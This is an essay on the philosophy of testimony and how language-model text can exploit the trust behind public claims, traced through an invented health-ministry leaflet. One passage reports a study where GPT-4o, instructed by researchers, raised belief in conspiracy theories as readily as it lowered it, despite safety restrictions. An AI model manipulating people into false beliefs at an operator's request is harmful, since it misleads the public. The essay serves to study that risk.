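# How large language models can exploit the trust that makes public testimony reliable

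## What makes public testimony reliable

In philosophy, testimony means telling others that something is so, in speech or writing, in a way that invites them to believe it on the teller's word. A diagnosis is testimony, and so are a newspaper report, a textbook and a government leaflet. Some text of this kind now comes from large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of writing and produce new text in response to instructions. Their output can look just like the testimony people normally trust, and readers may trust it even when nothing about how it was produced justifies that trust. Recognizing these cases requires some idea of what justifies trust in ordinary testimony.

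People depend almost entirely on each other's word. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, points out that people say they know their own birthday because their parents told them, and know the way to a restaurant because a man on the corner told them. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. The Royal Society of London's motto is *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* notes that scientists rely on one another everywhere, even in replication. Most people couldn't stop relying on testimony if they wanted to, because so much of it is hard to check. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* describes most of what we hear from each other as somewhere between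 fairly hard and very hard to verify for ourselves.

### Trust for reasons and trust by default

Almost no philosophers deny that people learn from testimony, but they disagree about what the hearer must contribute. In 1973, C. A. J. Coady used the terms "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" for the two sides. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionism puts the heavier burden on the hearer.

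Reductionists, including Hume, hold that believing someone is a form of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require the hearer to have positive reasons, not based on other testimony, to think the speaker's testimony reliable. The hearer must also have no unanswered reason for doubt, called an "undefeated defeater". Reductionists mainly want to avoid gullibility. Without the requirement for positive reasons, a person could justifiably believe a random blogger just because they had no reason to doubt the post.

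The reasons are hard to find. On the "global" version, they have to show that testimony in general is reliable. If I check what Alice said by asking Bill, then check Bill by asking Carly, I soon either return to Alice or need an endless line of further witnesses. Checking everything in person would avoid this problem, but nobody has time to confirm even a small part of history or medicine. Testimony in general may also be too mixed a category to have a single level of reliability. For example, friends are very reliable about their own taste in music but rather less reliable about politics.

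"Local" reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. Their critics reply that a three-year-old has no such reasons and still learns from a parent, and that a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to follow them. Tim Kenyon responds that the traveller knows more than it appears, because the setting provides information even when the speaker is unknown. Some philosophers also object that, on their reading of the experimental evidence, people are poor at spotting false testimony as they receive it, so a theory that makes justification depend on spotting it leaves very little justified belief. Others dispute that reading.

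Anti-reductionists don't require positive reasons for trusting testimony. They hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless there is an undefeated reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that honesty in speakers and credulity in hearers are as much a part of human nature as eyesight, and deserve the same default reliance. Tyler Burge argued more recently that intelligible speech indicates a rational source, and that a rational source by its nature aims at truth. Language models weaken this argument because they can produce intelligible prose on any subject. Whether or not they are rational, intelligibility no longer shows that the writer was a person who cared about the truth.

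The standard objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to believe or to doubt the report, so believing it seems irrational. Some anti-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, respond by requiring the hearer to watch for reasons to doubt, which brings their view much closer to reductionism.

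Several philosophers have settled on a hybrid view. In Lackey's version, the hearer needs reasons just strong enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This seems the most useful position for judging public statements because it distinguishes how good a statement looks to the reader from how good it is, which readers easily confuse. Goldberg illustrates the difference with a pair of cases. Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable speaker. He tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference, and she believes him. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he is making the story up, and Barney happens to have been there anyway. Wilma's belief is true in both versions. She has the same evidence and takes the same care, and she could not have noticed any difference in the conversation. But most people would credit her with knowledge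 only when Fred knew.

Unlike in the case of Fred and Wilma, often no single person stands behind public testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Deborah Tollefsen's example of the United Nations Population Commission, whose 47 members divided up the work on a 2002 report. Before publication, no member believed the report's combined claim about population trends in North, Central and South America, or had the evidence for it, because each had seen only a part. The Commission still seems to have testified to it. If a reader was right to believe the claim, it was because of how the members had arranged the work, since no individual's honesty could have been enough.

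### Claims that rest on a scaffold

Social epistemology is the study of how people come to know things with, through and sometimes in spite of one another. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) is "adversarial" because it deals with settings where those who communicate have both the incentive and the means to mislead. In the paper's account, a scaffolded assertion is a public claim whose credibility rests on some combination of four kinds of support: chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust.

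An invented case illustrates the four. A health ministry publishes a leaflet that recommends home monitoring, in which a device sends a patient's readings to a clinic, as a proven way of keeping patients out of hospital. The ministry took this claim from a consultancy's report, which took it from a review of the research, and on this point the review relied on a single trial. The trial enrolled 1,200 patients with heart failure, all over 75, and assigned half to monitoring and half to usual care. Over six months, 120 of the monitored patients (20%) and 150 of the others (25%) went into hospital. Deaths did not differ between the groups. The company that makes the device paid for the trial.

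The gap in admissions is 5 percentage points, and part of it could be due to chance. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move the figure, is √(0.20 × 0.80/600 + 0.25 × 0.75/600), or about 2.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 9.7 points. So the trial is decent evidence that monitoring reduced admissions for these patients over these six months, but weak evidence about how much, because the true benefit might be close to zero or close to ten points.

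The chain of testimony runs from the trial through the review and the consultancy to the ministry. People make inferences when they conclude more than the figures show, for instance that what happened to people over 75 in six months will happen to patients in general. Institutional certification is approval that readers take as a sign of checking, in this case the ministry's name on the cover. Readers also rely on tacit trust, which consists of unstated assumptions that most of them don't realize they are making. They assume that somebody at the ministry read the consultants' report, that the consultants read the review carefully, and that one of them would have mentioned it if the manufacturer had paid.

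Moldoveanu and Baum list what people with something to gain can do to such a claim. They can distort information, colour it, omit some of it, fabricate it or strategically under-specify it, and the gain may be private, reputational, rhetorical or material. The leaflet could distort the result by presenting fewer admissions as better health, or colour it by calling it a "breakthrough" when its interval nearly touches zero. It could omit the deaths or the manufacturer's money, which bear on what a reader may reasonably conclude. It could also fabricate a second trial. "Studies show that patients benefit" is under-specified, since it names no study, no group of patients and no benefit, so nobody could show that the ministry was wrong.

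A leaflet could mislead badly even if every sentence in it were true, because omission, unlike fabrication, doesn't require a falsehood, and vagueness usually doesn't either. Checking each sentence for truth will miss this.

Moldoveanu and Baum also claim that three familiar descriptions of bad information do not adequately capture these practices. An epistemic bubble, in C. Thi Nguyen's usage, is a setting where people mostly meet content that confirms what they think. An echo chamber also actively discredits outsiders. Accounts of misinformation diffusion treat a belief like a virus that spreads through a network. None of these fits the leaflet's reader well. She may read widely, distrust nobody in particular and have heard no rumours. She goes wrong because she trusts a ministry, which is usually sensible, and more exposure to other opinions would not obviously help her.

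The complaint is fair for the simple contagion models, since the people in them neither gather evidence nor weigh it, but it needs some qualification for the wider field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes network models, by James Weatherall and colleagues among others, that formalize misleading by omission. In these models, a propagandist misleads the public without fraud by passing on a biased sample of real results. Several writers have also stopped requiring that misleading content be false. Moldoveanu and Baum add a central question about how people exploit the "commitments and entitlements" that normally make scaffolded assertions trustworthy.

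### Commitments and entitlements

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed a technical sense of the two words in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He holds that the meaning of a claim lies in what it follows from and what follows from it, a view called inferentialism. He pictures conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to.

A speaker who asserts something is committed to the claim and its consequences. If a health ministry's leaflet recommends monitoring to heart patients of every age, the ministry is committed to the claim that monitoring benefits sixty-year-old patients, even if the trial behind the leaflet included nobody under 75. Listeners assume by default that the speaker has adequate support for the claim and is therefore entitled to make it. This entitles them to repeat it, so a reader may pass the claim on to a neighbour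 and, if the neighbour objects, point to the ministry. In return for this trust, the speaker accepts a duty to show the entitlement if someone reasonably challenges it, either by giving a reason from which the claim follows or by deferring to somebody else who asserted it.

Like anti-reductionism, this view gives the hearer a presumptive right to trust, but it does so because the speaker must answer for the claim if challenged. It also explains how testimony can be legitimate after passing through a long chain of people. If challenged, the ministry can point to its consultants, the consultants to the reviewers, and the reviewers to the trial. The researchers who ran the trial cannot defer to anyone else, so they must produce their data. When each link is sound and supports what the next person says, an official who has never seen a hospital ward can properly tell the public about hospital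 admissions. In a similar example from Lackey, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately from good textbooks, and Lackey argues that the pupils gain knowledge the teacher lacks.

Public testimony is vulnerable because listeners grant the entitlement by default, so a claim can lack the support they assume it has for a while before anyone notices. Exploitation of trust means gaining belief from signs of support when the support is missing or does not cover the claim, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, the trial in the leaflet's chain is real, but an official who cited it for a claim about patients of all ages, or about deaths, would be exploiting trust because the trial supported neither claim.

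The last clause of the definition makes it broader than ordinary talk of exploiting people, and broader than Moldoveanu and Baum's emphasis on incentives might suggest. It is this broad because intention matters a great deal for blame but doesn't change what the reader had good grounds to believe. Wilma was in the same position whether Fred knew what he told her or made it up, and a reader is in the same position whether a false impression came from a schemer or from a careless summary.

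### Who, if anyone, means to mislead

When a language model helps write a public claim, the intention to mislead can come from different sources. In the most familiar case, a person wants to deceive and uses the model as a writing tool. For example, someone at the device company asks for a warm account of the trial that leaves out who paid for it. The commitment is that person's, just as it would be if a junior colleague had written the draft, though the model may well make the work faster and the prose more convincing.

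The intention may instead belong to an operator, the organisation that sets up a model for others to use and writes its standing instructions, which users generally do not see. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers took the operator's role. They had 2,724 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. A version whose safety restrictions the researchers had removed raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version gave very similar results, so the restrictions did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories. Participants also rated the model more positively when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI increased more.

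The size of the effect may not carry over to newer models or firmer opinions, because the study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and all the participants began undecided, which presumably made them easier to sway in either direction. The direction of the ratings is more worrying for anyone judging a statement, because feeling pleased and reassured after a conversation was no sign that a participant had heard the truth.

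Testimony can become misleading without anyone intending it. Suppose a ministry official asks a model to cut the consultants' summary to two sentences, and the model drops the patients' ages and the six-month limit. A narrow finding then becomes a general one. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers an explanation of why this is easy to miss. A model builds its text step by step from learned patterns of what tends to follow what, and the result is often indistinguishable from a human judgment although, on this account, no judgment produced it. The user is left to evaluate the text, and can more easily skip doing so. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and one can dispute the claim that models make no judgments. But even if they do make some, the user still has to evaluate the text and can still easily skip it. When a person summarises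 a report, readers can usually assume that the person read it and thought the summary fair. A fluent summary from a model invites the same assumption, though possibly nobody has done either.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can testify, but the harm does not depend on the answer. Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which someone reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, in which the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey it. A leaflet with a ministry's name on it meets the hearer's condition whether a person or a model wrote it.

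All of this could happen to the same leaflet. The manufacturer's staff might have used a model to write a flattering account of the trial, the consultants might have used an assistant whose operator had told it to favour certain products, and the official at the end might only have wanted something short. A patient who reads the leaflet sees one confident sentence about staying out of hospital and cannot tell from it which of these things happened, if any.

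## Reconstructing the chain behind a claim

The patient has only one sentence to go on, but a checker with more time can work backwards from it. An audit starts with a list of everyone who handled the claim, including any program that reworded it. Without needing to judge who was honest, the checker then notes where each of them got the claim, what information they had when they passed it on, and what they added by inference.

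Moldoveanu and Baum propose auditing scaffolded assertions with epistemic networks, or "epinets". *I Think You Think I Think You're Lying* (2011) treats trust as a state that depends on people's beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs. The book *Epinets* (2014) turns this idea into tools for studying social networks. An ordinary network diagram has a dot for each person and a line for each relationship. An epinet also has an entry for each statement that matters to those people, and it records who knows the statement and who knows that somebody else knows it.

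*Epistemic Networks* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2021) describes a job interview. Alice has falsely written on her CV that she won an engineering contest at her college in 2018. Bob, who is interviewing her, knows that his own son won an engineering contest there that year. Alice doesn't know this, and the possibility hasn't occurred to her. A diagram of who is talking to whom would not show what Alice and Bob each know about the contest or about each other.

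They also tried the method on 11 academics in one area of a North American management school. They asked each person whether five statements about a proposed doctoral programme, all checkable against a document, were true, and what they thought their colleagues knew. People at the centre of the department's networks were not reliably better informed about what the others knew. One tight group of three agreed unusually often, and their shared beliefs were wrong. Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a good reason to record what each person in a chain knew instead of guessing it from their standing.

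A checker also needs a neutral way to record what each claim is based on. *Symposium* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents doing scientific work must link each assertion to evidence or defer to an earlier assertion. Its designers call the link "grounded by" rather than "supported by" because it doesn't establish whether the material counts for or against the assertion. An auditor can likewise record that the consultants relied on the review before asking whether the review supports their claim.

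The essay *A full epistemic stack* points out that empirical knowledge ultimately rests on observations, so the tracing stops at somebody who observed something. For the leaflet, that means the trial staff who recorded which patients went into hospital.

### Trust in integrity and trust in competence

A source in the chain can fail by not passing on what it knew or by not knowing. Moldoveanu and Baum (2021), in *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms*, distinguish these failures by splitting trust into two parts. Let P be any statement relevant to the dealings between A and B.

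- **Trust in integrity:** A knows that B asserts P if and only if B knows P.
- **Trust in competence:** A knows that B knows P if and only if P is true.

A reader who trusts the ministry's integrity assumes that it tells the public everything it knows about home monitoring and nothing it doesn't know. If she also trusts its competence, she assumes that it knows every relevant truth about the subject. Together, these assumptions imply that the ministry will assert something about home monitoring if and only if it is true.

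The paper's wording and its formula for competence differ slightly. The wording uses "iff" (if and only if), but the formula includes only one direction: if P is true, B knows it. The definition above follows the wording, because the proof that trust is transitive uses both directions. Strictly speaking, the second direction is redundant, since on Moldoveanu and Baum's account nobody can know something false. They seem to want it to mean that B doesn't believe falsehoods, but for that the definition would have to cover what B believes as well as what B knows. A checker should ask whether an official could have missed a true finding or accepted a false one.

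Trust this strong makes silence informative. If B distrusted A and knew it, B would tell her, so A can infer from B's silence that B trusts her. Likewise, a reader who trusted the ministry this much could conclude from the leaflet that the manufacturer hadn't paid for the trial, since otherwise the ministry would have mentioned it. She would be wrong, and so would a reader who made the same assumption tacitly.

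Moldoveanu and Baum also describe a weak form of trust, in which people share what they are aware of knowing. What they say is true but may not be the whole truth. A reader with only weak trust in the ministry can believe the leaflet's sentences but can't conclude anything from what it leaves out. It is hard to think of a public body that deserves strong trust on any broad subject, because it would have to know everything relevant and publish all of it.

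The checker can also use the split to decide what to ask. If the reviewers noticed who paid for the trial and left it out, they fell short of integrity in the strong sense, and the checker would ask them why. The consultants' integrity may be perfect if they never learned who paid, in which case the checker would ask what they read.

### The proof that trust is transitive

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" isn't. If trust were transitive, a reader who trusted the ministry, which trusted its consultants, would also trust the consultants. By the same reasoning, she would trust every earlier source back to the trial, and would have little need for an audit.

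Moldoveanu and Baum prove that trust in their strong sense is transitive. With A as the reader, B as the ministry and C as the consultants, the proof runs as follows:

1. B trusts C's integrity. So B knows the statement "C asserts R if and only if C knows R", where R is any relevant statement. Call this whole statement S.
2. B asserts whatever relevant things B knows, because A's trust in B's integrity is itself knowledge and so can't be mistaken. So B asserts S.
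3. A knows that B asserts only what B knows, and that nobody can know a falsehood. So A knows S, and knowing S is the same thing as trusting C's integrity.
4. The same steps, with "C knows R if and only if R is true" in place of S, show that A trusts C's competence.

The argument cleverly treats C's reliability as one more fact for B to pass on. It works given the definitions, but ordinary trust doesn't fit them.

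In step 2, B tells A how reliable C is. But under the weak form of trust, B might say nothing about C. The leaflet doesn't mention the consultants, so it gives the reader no claim about their reliability to believe or doubt.

Step 3 depends on defining trust as a kind of knowledge, so that nobody can trust a person who isn't trustworthy. This leaves out most of what people mean by the word. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) argues that trust has to allow for failure, because otherwise it would be certainty. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, makes a similar point about online security, where people trust because they can't check. He borrows an example from Helen Nissenbaum, in which Alice feels safe in a room with a psychopath because he is in shackles, and so isn't trusting him. If the ministry only believes that its consultants are reliable,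 it may be mistaken, and the reader can no longer infer that they are reliable from the fact that the ministry vouches for them.

Ordinary trust also comes in degrees and covers some subjects but not others. A person might trust a friend to repay ten dollars but not ten thousand. Alfano's *The Topology of Communities of Trust* (2016) calls the subject of trust its "field" and holds that people always trust someone with respect to a field. To trust a stranger through a middleman, a person must also trust the middleman's judgement about who is trustworthy in that field. The ministry might be excellent at hospital statistics but poor at choosing consultants.

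Even honest testimony based on sound judgement may mislead. In an example from Christianson, Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he honestly recommends Carol's, which has always served him well. But Carol gives Bob special treatment because she wants to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob didn't know that his experience wouldn't carry over to Alice. Similarly, a finding about patients over 75 can mislead a sixty-year-old.

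Christianson also constructs a proof that trust is transitive, which fails because two people can learn different things from the same words. Alice hears Carol say something. She reasons that Bob, who trusts Carol, would believe it if he heard it, and that since Bob is competent, she should believe it too. This argument never uses Bob's honesty, which is a sign that something is wrong. In the counterexample, Carol holds a spare copy of Bob's digital key and sends him a message through Alice giving a string of digits as his key. Bob knows this means that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes the message literally and ends up with a false belief, although Bob has told her nothing.

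This can happen in public communication without anyone arranging a code. Suppose the trial team reports a "significant" reduction in admissions. A statistician takes this to mean that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, which is true of the trial. A patient who reads the same word in a leaflet is likely to think the reduction was large. The checker should therefore note the intended audience at each link.

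A chain of trust still has some value despite these objections. Alfano argues that it gives some reason to trust the person at the far end, because people who are good at something are usually better than average at recognising others who are good at it, and because well-meaning people don't knowingly send others to someone who will betray them. Other evidence can outweigh that reason. This seems about right for a ministry and its consultants. The ministry's choice of them is some evidence in their favour, but it can't replace looking at their report.

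Reliance, however, passes along the chain. Christianson points out that if Alice relies on Bob, and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, worried about accounts of trust that let one person add to another's trust assumptions without her consent, and sometimes without her awareness. The reader of the leaflet may trust only the ministry, but she also depends on the reviewers. The checker's map should include everyone the reader relies on, including people she has never heard of.

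### Trust conduits and hidden links

Moldoveanu and Baum use the term "trust conduit" for a path through a network on which each person trusts the next. In one such conduit, a patient trusts the ministry, which trusts its consultants, who trust the reviewers, who trust the trial team. Information should flow towards the patient, from the trusted to the truster, although the paper says it flows the other way. In a "trust corridor", trust runs in both directions, so people can check a rumour with neighbours on either side.

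The paper defines facts as information that has travelled along a trust conduit, and rumours as information that hasn't. This is reasonable for the strong kind of trust, which can't be misplaced. For ordinary trust, the definition would be dangerous, because people who sincerely trust each other can pass on an error, which would then count as a fact. A checker who finds a conduit has learned why each person believed the next, but still has to find out whether they were right.

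On a "security conduit", everyone on the path also knows who else is on it, knows that the others know, and so on, so A would recognise an outsider immediately. On an ordinary conduit, someone whom B knows and A doesn't can join the conversation, and A can't tell whether to trust the newcomer without asking B. Public testimony almost never travels along a security conduit. Readers don't know who drafted an official leaflet, so they wouldn't notice if another person or a program were added to the chain.

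How much danger this puts them in depends on whether they realise that they don't know. Moldoveanu and Baum call a person ignorant of something if she knows that she doesn't know it, and oblivious to it if she doesn't realise that she doesn't know it. An ignorant person asks questions when the matter becomes relevant, but an oblivious person has no reason to.

In their example, Alan emails Betty and sends a blind copy to her boss, Charles. Charles can see that Betty received the email, but she can't see that he did. If she is ignorant, she knows that Alan may have copied somebody in but not whether he did, and she will watch both men for signs. If she is oblivious, the possibility hasn't occurred to her, so she won't be on her guard, even though the email she received looks the same.

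The reader of a leaflet is in a similar position if a language model has rewritten one of the links. If she knows that officials sometimes use models to shorten reports and wonders whether this one did, she is ignorant, and she can ask the ministry whether anyone compared the short version with the long one. If she assumes without thinking that an official read and summarized the report, she is oblivious. She may know that such models exist and still never connect that knowledge with the leaflet.

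The official knows he used a model, but he too may not know what it left out. If he hasn't read the consultants' report, he doesn't know that it gave the patients' ages, and nothing in the summary would make him wonder. Telling readers that a model was used would let them know to ask about the rewriting, but the official still wouldn't know what had been removed.

Drawing the map helps with both. A blank cell shows the checker what information she still needs to look for. A missing row is worse, because nothing prompts her to look. Even when the chain seems complete, she can ask at each handover whether anyone or anything else handled the text in between.

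### The home-monitoring claim, link by link

The finished map of the invented leaflet might look like this, if the official did use a model to shorten the consultants' summary.

| Link | Source in front of it | Wording passed on | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team | Patients' hospital records | Over six months, 20% of monitored heart-failure patients over 75 went into hospital, against 25% of the others. Deaths did not differ. The manufacturer paid for the trial. | Individual records became percentages |
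| Reviewers | The trial report | In one trial, monitoring reduced admissions from 25% to 20% over six months among heart-failure patients over 75. Deaths did not differ. | Lost the funding; added that monitoring caused the difference |
| Consultants | The review | Monitoring cuts admissions by a fifth over six months in heart-failure patients over 75. | Lost the deaths and the fact that there was only one trial; turned one result into a general rule |
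| Language model | The consultants' summary | Monitoring cuts hospital admissions by a fifth in patients with heart failure. | Lost the age limit and the six months |
| Ministry official | The model's summary | Home monitoring is a proven way of keeping patients out of hospital. | Lost the heart failure and the size of the effect; added "proven" |

No single row looks outrageous. The reviewers' inference that monitoring caused the difference may be reasonable, depending on how the trial team assigned patients to the two groups. The consultants' "fifth" is correct, since 5 is a fifth of 25, although it sounds bigger than five percentage points. Their change of tense from "reduced" to "cuts" is easier to miss. It turns a report of what happened in one trial into a prediction about patients in general, which nothing in the review established.

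Each link also limits what people later in the chain can know. If the reviewers don't mention the manufacturer's money, the consultants can't learn about it from the review. The official can't recover the age limit from the model's sentence, although the consultants' report may be at hand. Everyone can defer in good faith to the source immediately before them, as Brandom's account of entitlement allows, and the leaflet can still contain a claim that nobody in the chain had grounds to make.

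This map separates integrity from competence. The trial team did well on both. The reviewers probably knew about the funding and didn't pass it on. The official may have sincerely believed every word of the leaflet, but he didn't know that monitoring kept patients in general out of hospital, because the trial hadn't shown it. For the model, the checker can just record the text that went in and the text that came out, and leave open whether the model knows anything.

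A real checker might have only the bottom row to start with. She might ask the ministry for its source, get the consultants' report, and follow its references to the review and then the trial. The model's row is the hardest to fill in, because the leaflet may contain no trace of the model and the official may not have kept the intermediate draft. Her first clue might be that the consultants gave an age limit and the ministry didn't, but a hurried official could have dropped the limit without a model's help.

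### How much of the claim survives

Before she has seen the documents, a checker can make a rough estimate of how well a claim is likely to survive its journey. Suppose that each of the four human links preserves the claim with probability 0.95. "Preserves" means that the new wording doesn't invite any stronger conclusion than the old one. The chance that all four preserve it is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

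Now add the model's summary as a fifth link, and suppose that it preserves the claim with probability 0.70. The chance falls to

0.95⁴ × 0.70 ≈ 0.57.

These figures are illustrative, and 0.70 is not an estimate of how well any particular model summarises. They show that a chain of fairly dependable links can be much less dependable than any one of them, and that a single weak link can do more damage than all the others combined. A reader who didn't know about the model would have counted only four links and calculated 0.81.

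Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links fail independently, but they may not. A claim with many qualifications is hard for everybody to preserve, so failures may cluster in the same cases. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the chance that all five links preserve the claim rises to 0.70, the figure for the weakest link. This is the best case for a chain of testimony, although *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide on computer security, equates the security of a whole network of trust with that of its weakest link as a general rule. If the failures never overlap, the chance is 1 − (4 × 0.05 + 0.30) = 0.50. Without assuming independence, we can conclude only that the chance is between 0.50 and 0.70.

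The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a damaged claim. In practice, a doctor at the ministry might remember the trial and put the age limit back. If someone corrects half of the summary's failures, that step preserves the claim with probability 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the total rises from 0.57 to about 0.69. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) models repair in an idealised network where people and language models exchange statements as equal participants. They drift from the truth, correct themselves, fabricate new claims and detect one another's errors, each at a separate rate. In this model, even a small chance of outside review for each false claim shifts the whole network towards truth.

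Treating preservation as all or nothing is a simplification too, since losing the word "about" matters less than losing the age limit. Nor is 0.57 the probability that the leaflet is true. If the trial was wrong, a perfect chain would deliver a false claim, and a distorted claim could be true by luck, like Wilma's belief about Barney.

Despite these limits, the arithmetic is useful for deciding where to spend effort. Making all four human links perfect would raise the total only to 0.70. Checking the model's summary until it was as dependable as the other links would raise the total to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The checker would need only two documents.

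## Finding out who answers for the words

The consultants' summary and the model's shorter version would show the checker that the age limit had been dropped, but not who should have kept it or who now owes the patient a correction. To find that out, the checker has to ask who answers for the leaflet's words, and that person may never have worked on them.

### Questions, corrections and blame

A patient who doubts the leaflet needs someone she can ask which patients the ministry meant and how it knows, because she won't learn much by rereading it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* treats openness to such questions as part of what makes an utterance an assertion. Even "I don't know" from the official would be useful, because whoever is checking would then know to ask the consultants.

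Correcting a claim usually takes more than editing a sentence. If the ministry admits that the trial included nobody under 75, it should also reconsider anything else it based on the wider claim, such as a plan to buy devices for patients in their sixties. That requires someone who remembers what the ministry said and can act on the correction.

Speakers who can be blamed have something to lose, and readers can use a record of past errors to decide whom to believe. Löhr adds in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that an assertion creates a duty to particular people. Someone who tells you that the bank opens on Sundays owes you a true statement and a good reason for making it. If the bank is closed, you have a complaint against that person that a passer-by doesn't have. A misled patient likewise has a complaint of her own against the ministry.

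A chatbot can imitate much of this. It will keep taking questions, and it will usually apologise when a user points out a mistake. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz argue in *Bullshit chatbot apologies* that these apologies are empty, because a real apology takes responsibility and chatbots only echo what people say. Even if they are wrong, an apology in one conversation usually does not help the next person who asks the same question.

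### Whether generated text is testimony

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust, which (unlike mere reliance) somebody can betray. Freiman accepts that machines fail on all three counts. But people do form beliefs from what chatbots tell them, and a chatbot differs from a thermometer because it produces sentences. He therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

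1. The output states a proposition or lets the hearer infer one.
2. An AI generates the content and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. The hearer experiences the output much as she would experience testimony from a person.

A recorded railway announcement and a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud both fail the second condition, because a person composed the words. A virtual assistant that assembles its own sentence about vaccination figures from World Health Organization data can qualify.

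In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that a new label doesn't tell anyone when to rely on the output. Freiman's formal definition of when a person "obtains knowledge" by AI-testimony supports this objection, because apart from the three conditions it requires only that the proposition be true. If a chatbot had invented the story about Barney's conference, and Barney happened to be there, Wilma would count as knowing that he was there.

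Bell's other objection matters more for public statements. In Bell's example, a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one as her own. Her professor spots the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony, although generated text in journalism and politics often reaches readers this way. The leaflet would probably fall outside the category too. But Freiman designed the category for conversations with machines, and he leaves to future work how responsibility is divided among the "many hands" behind those machines.

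Bell prefers to reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, except where the differences between them matter to the question. For example, someone choosing between two AI systems on an unfamiliar subject would compare their track records and look for bias, as they would with two human experts. This is sensible advice about reliability, but it doesn't help with accountability, because Bell notes that people, unlike AIs, are vulnerable to the consequences of their mistakes and can be proper targets of resentment.

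In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) defends AI testimony and argues that there is no need for "quasi-testimony", an in-between category that Freiman and Boaz Miller introduced earlier. This view is appealingly simple, since a hearer can learn a train time from a generated sentence much as she would from a clerk. The best reply is Sanford Goldberg's point, quoted by Freiman, that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, and never the computer. If generated text is testimony in the full sense, it comes from a testifier that nobody can blame. Weng Hong seems to recognise that more is needed, because the article also looks for norms for accepting such testimony.

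*LLM-generated text is not testimony* takes the opposite side. It mainly argues that two identical texts can deserve different responses, because readers care about the thinking behind the words and want to see how it develops. The essay claims that generated text has no such thinking behind it. It adds that someone who posts surprising generated claims without investigating them doesn't know enough to post them, and someone who has investigated them could write something better.

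In the comments, one reader objected that models do investigate, since GPT-5 had written code and corrected itself while working on a scientific task. The essay's author replied that "investigation" meant the kind that produces novel concepts, but this drops most of the word's ordinary meaning. Another commenter argued that the value of a text doesn't always depend on who produced it. A number that disproved the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in arithmetic, would be equally valuable from any source because anyone could check it, but a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses would be worthless if a model had made them up. Most public claims are more like the veterans' accounts, because the people who rely on them usually can't check them; a patient can't rerun a clinical trial, for example.

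A third commenter thought the argument needed no theory of machine minds. Anyone who passes off generated text as their own takes responsibility for words they may not have read closely, just as they would if they had hired a ghostwriter. The essay comes close to this when it says that generated text "is not your testimony" even if models turn out to have minds. That is plausible if it means that the text is poor evidence of what the person who posted it thinks. But that person is still responsible for the claim, and the essay itself rejects the excuse that a false post was only generated text.

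### Why the usual checks fit chatbots badly

A reader might not care what philosophers call the text, and simply want to know whether to believe it. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five ways in which people assess claims they find online and argues that none of them suits chatbots well:

- **Authority** doesn't apply, because a chatbot has a model of how people talk and no concern for the truth.
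- **Expert style** usually accompanies some knowledge in people, but a model can produce the style without it.
- **Plausible content** helps only to rule out absurd answers, because a chatbot doesn't separate its guesses from its assertions.
- **Calibration**, which means testing a source on what one already knows, can mislead. In 2023, ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then get a closely related thesis badly wrong.
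- **Sampling** several chatbots is little better than asking one.

The examples come from 2023 and are now outdated. Models that look things up and test their own work rely on more than patterns in how people talk, so the argument about authority has become much weaker. Magnus's point about moving targets holds up better. A company can change its chatbot between one conversation and the next, so a good record may belong to a version that is no longer running.

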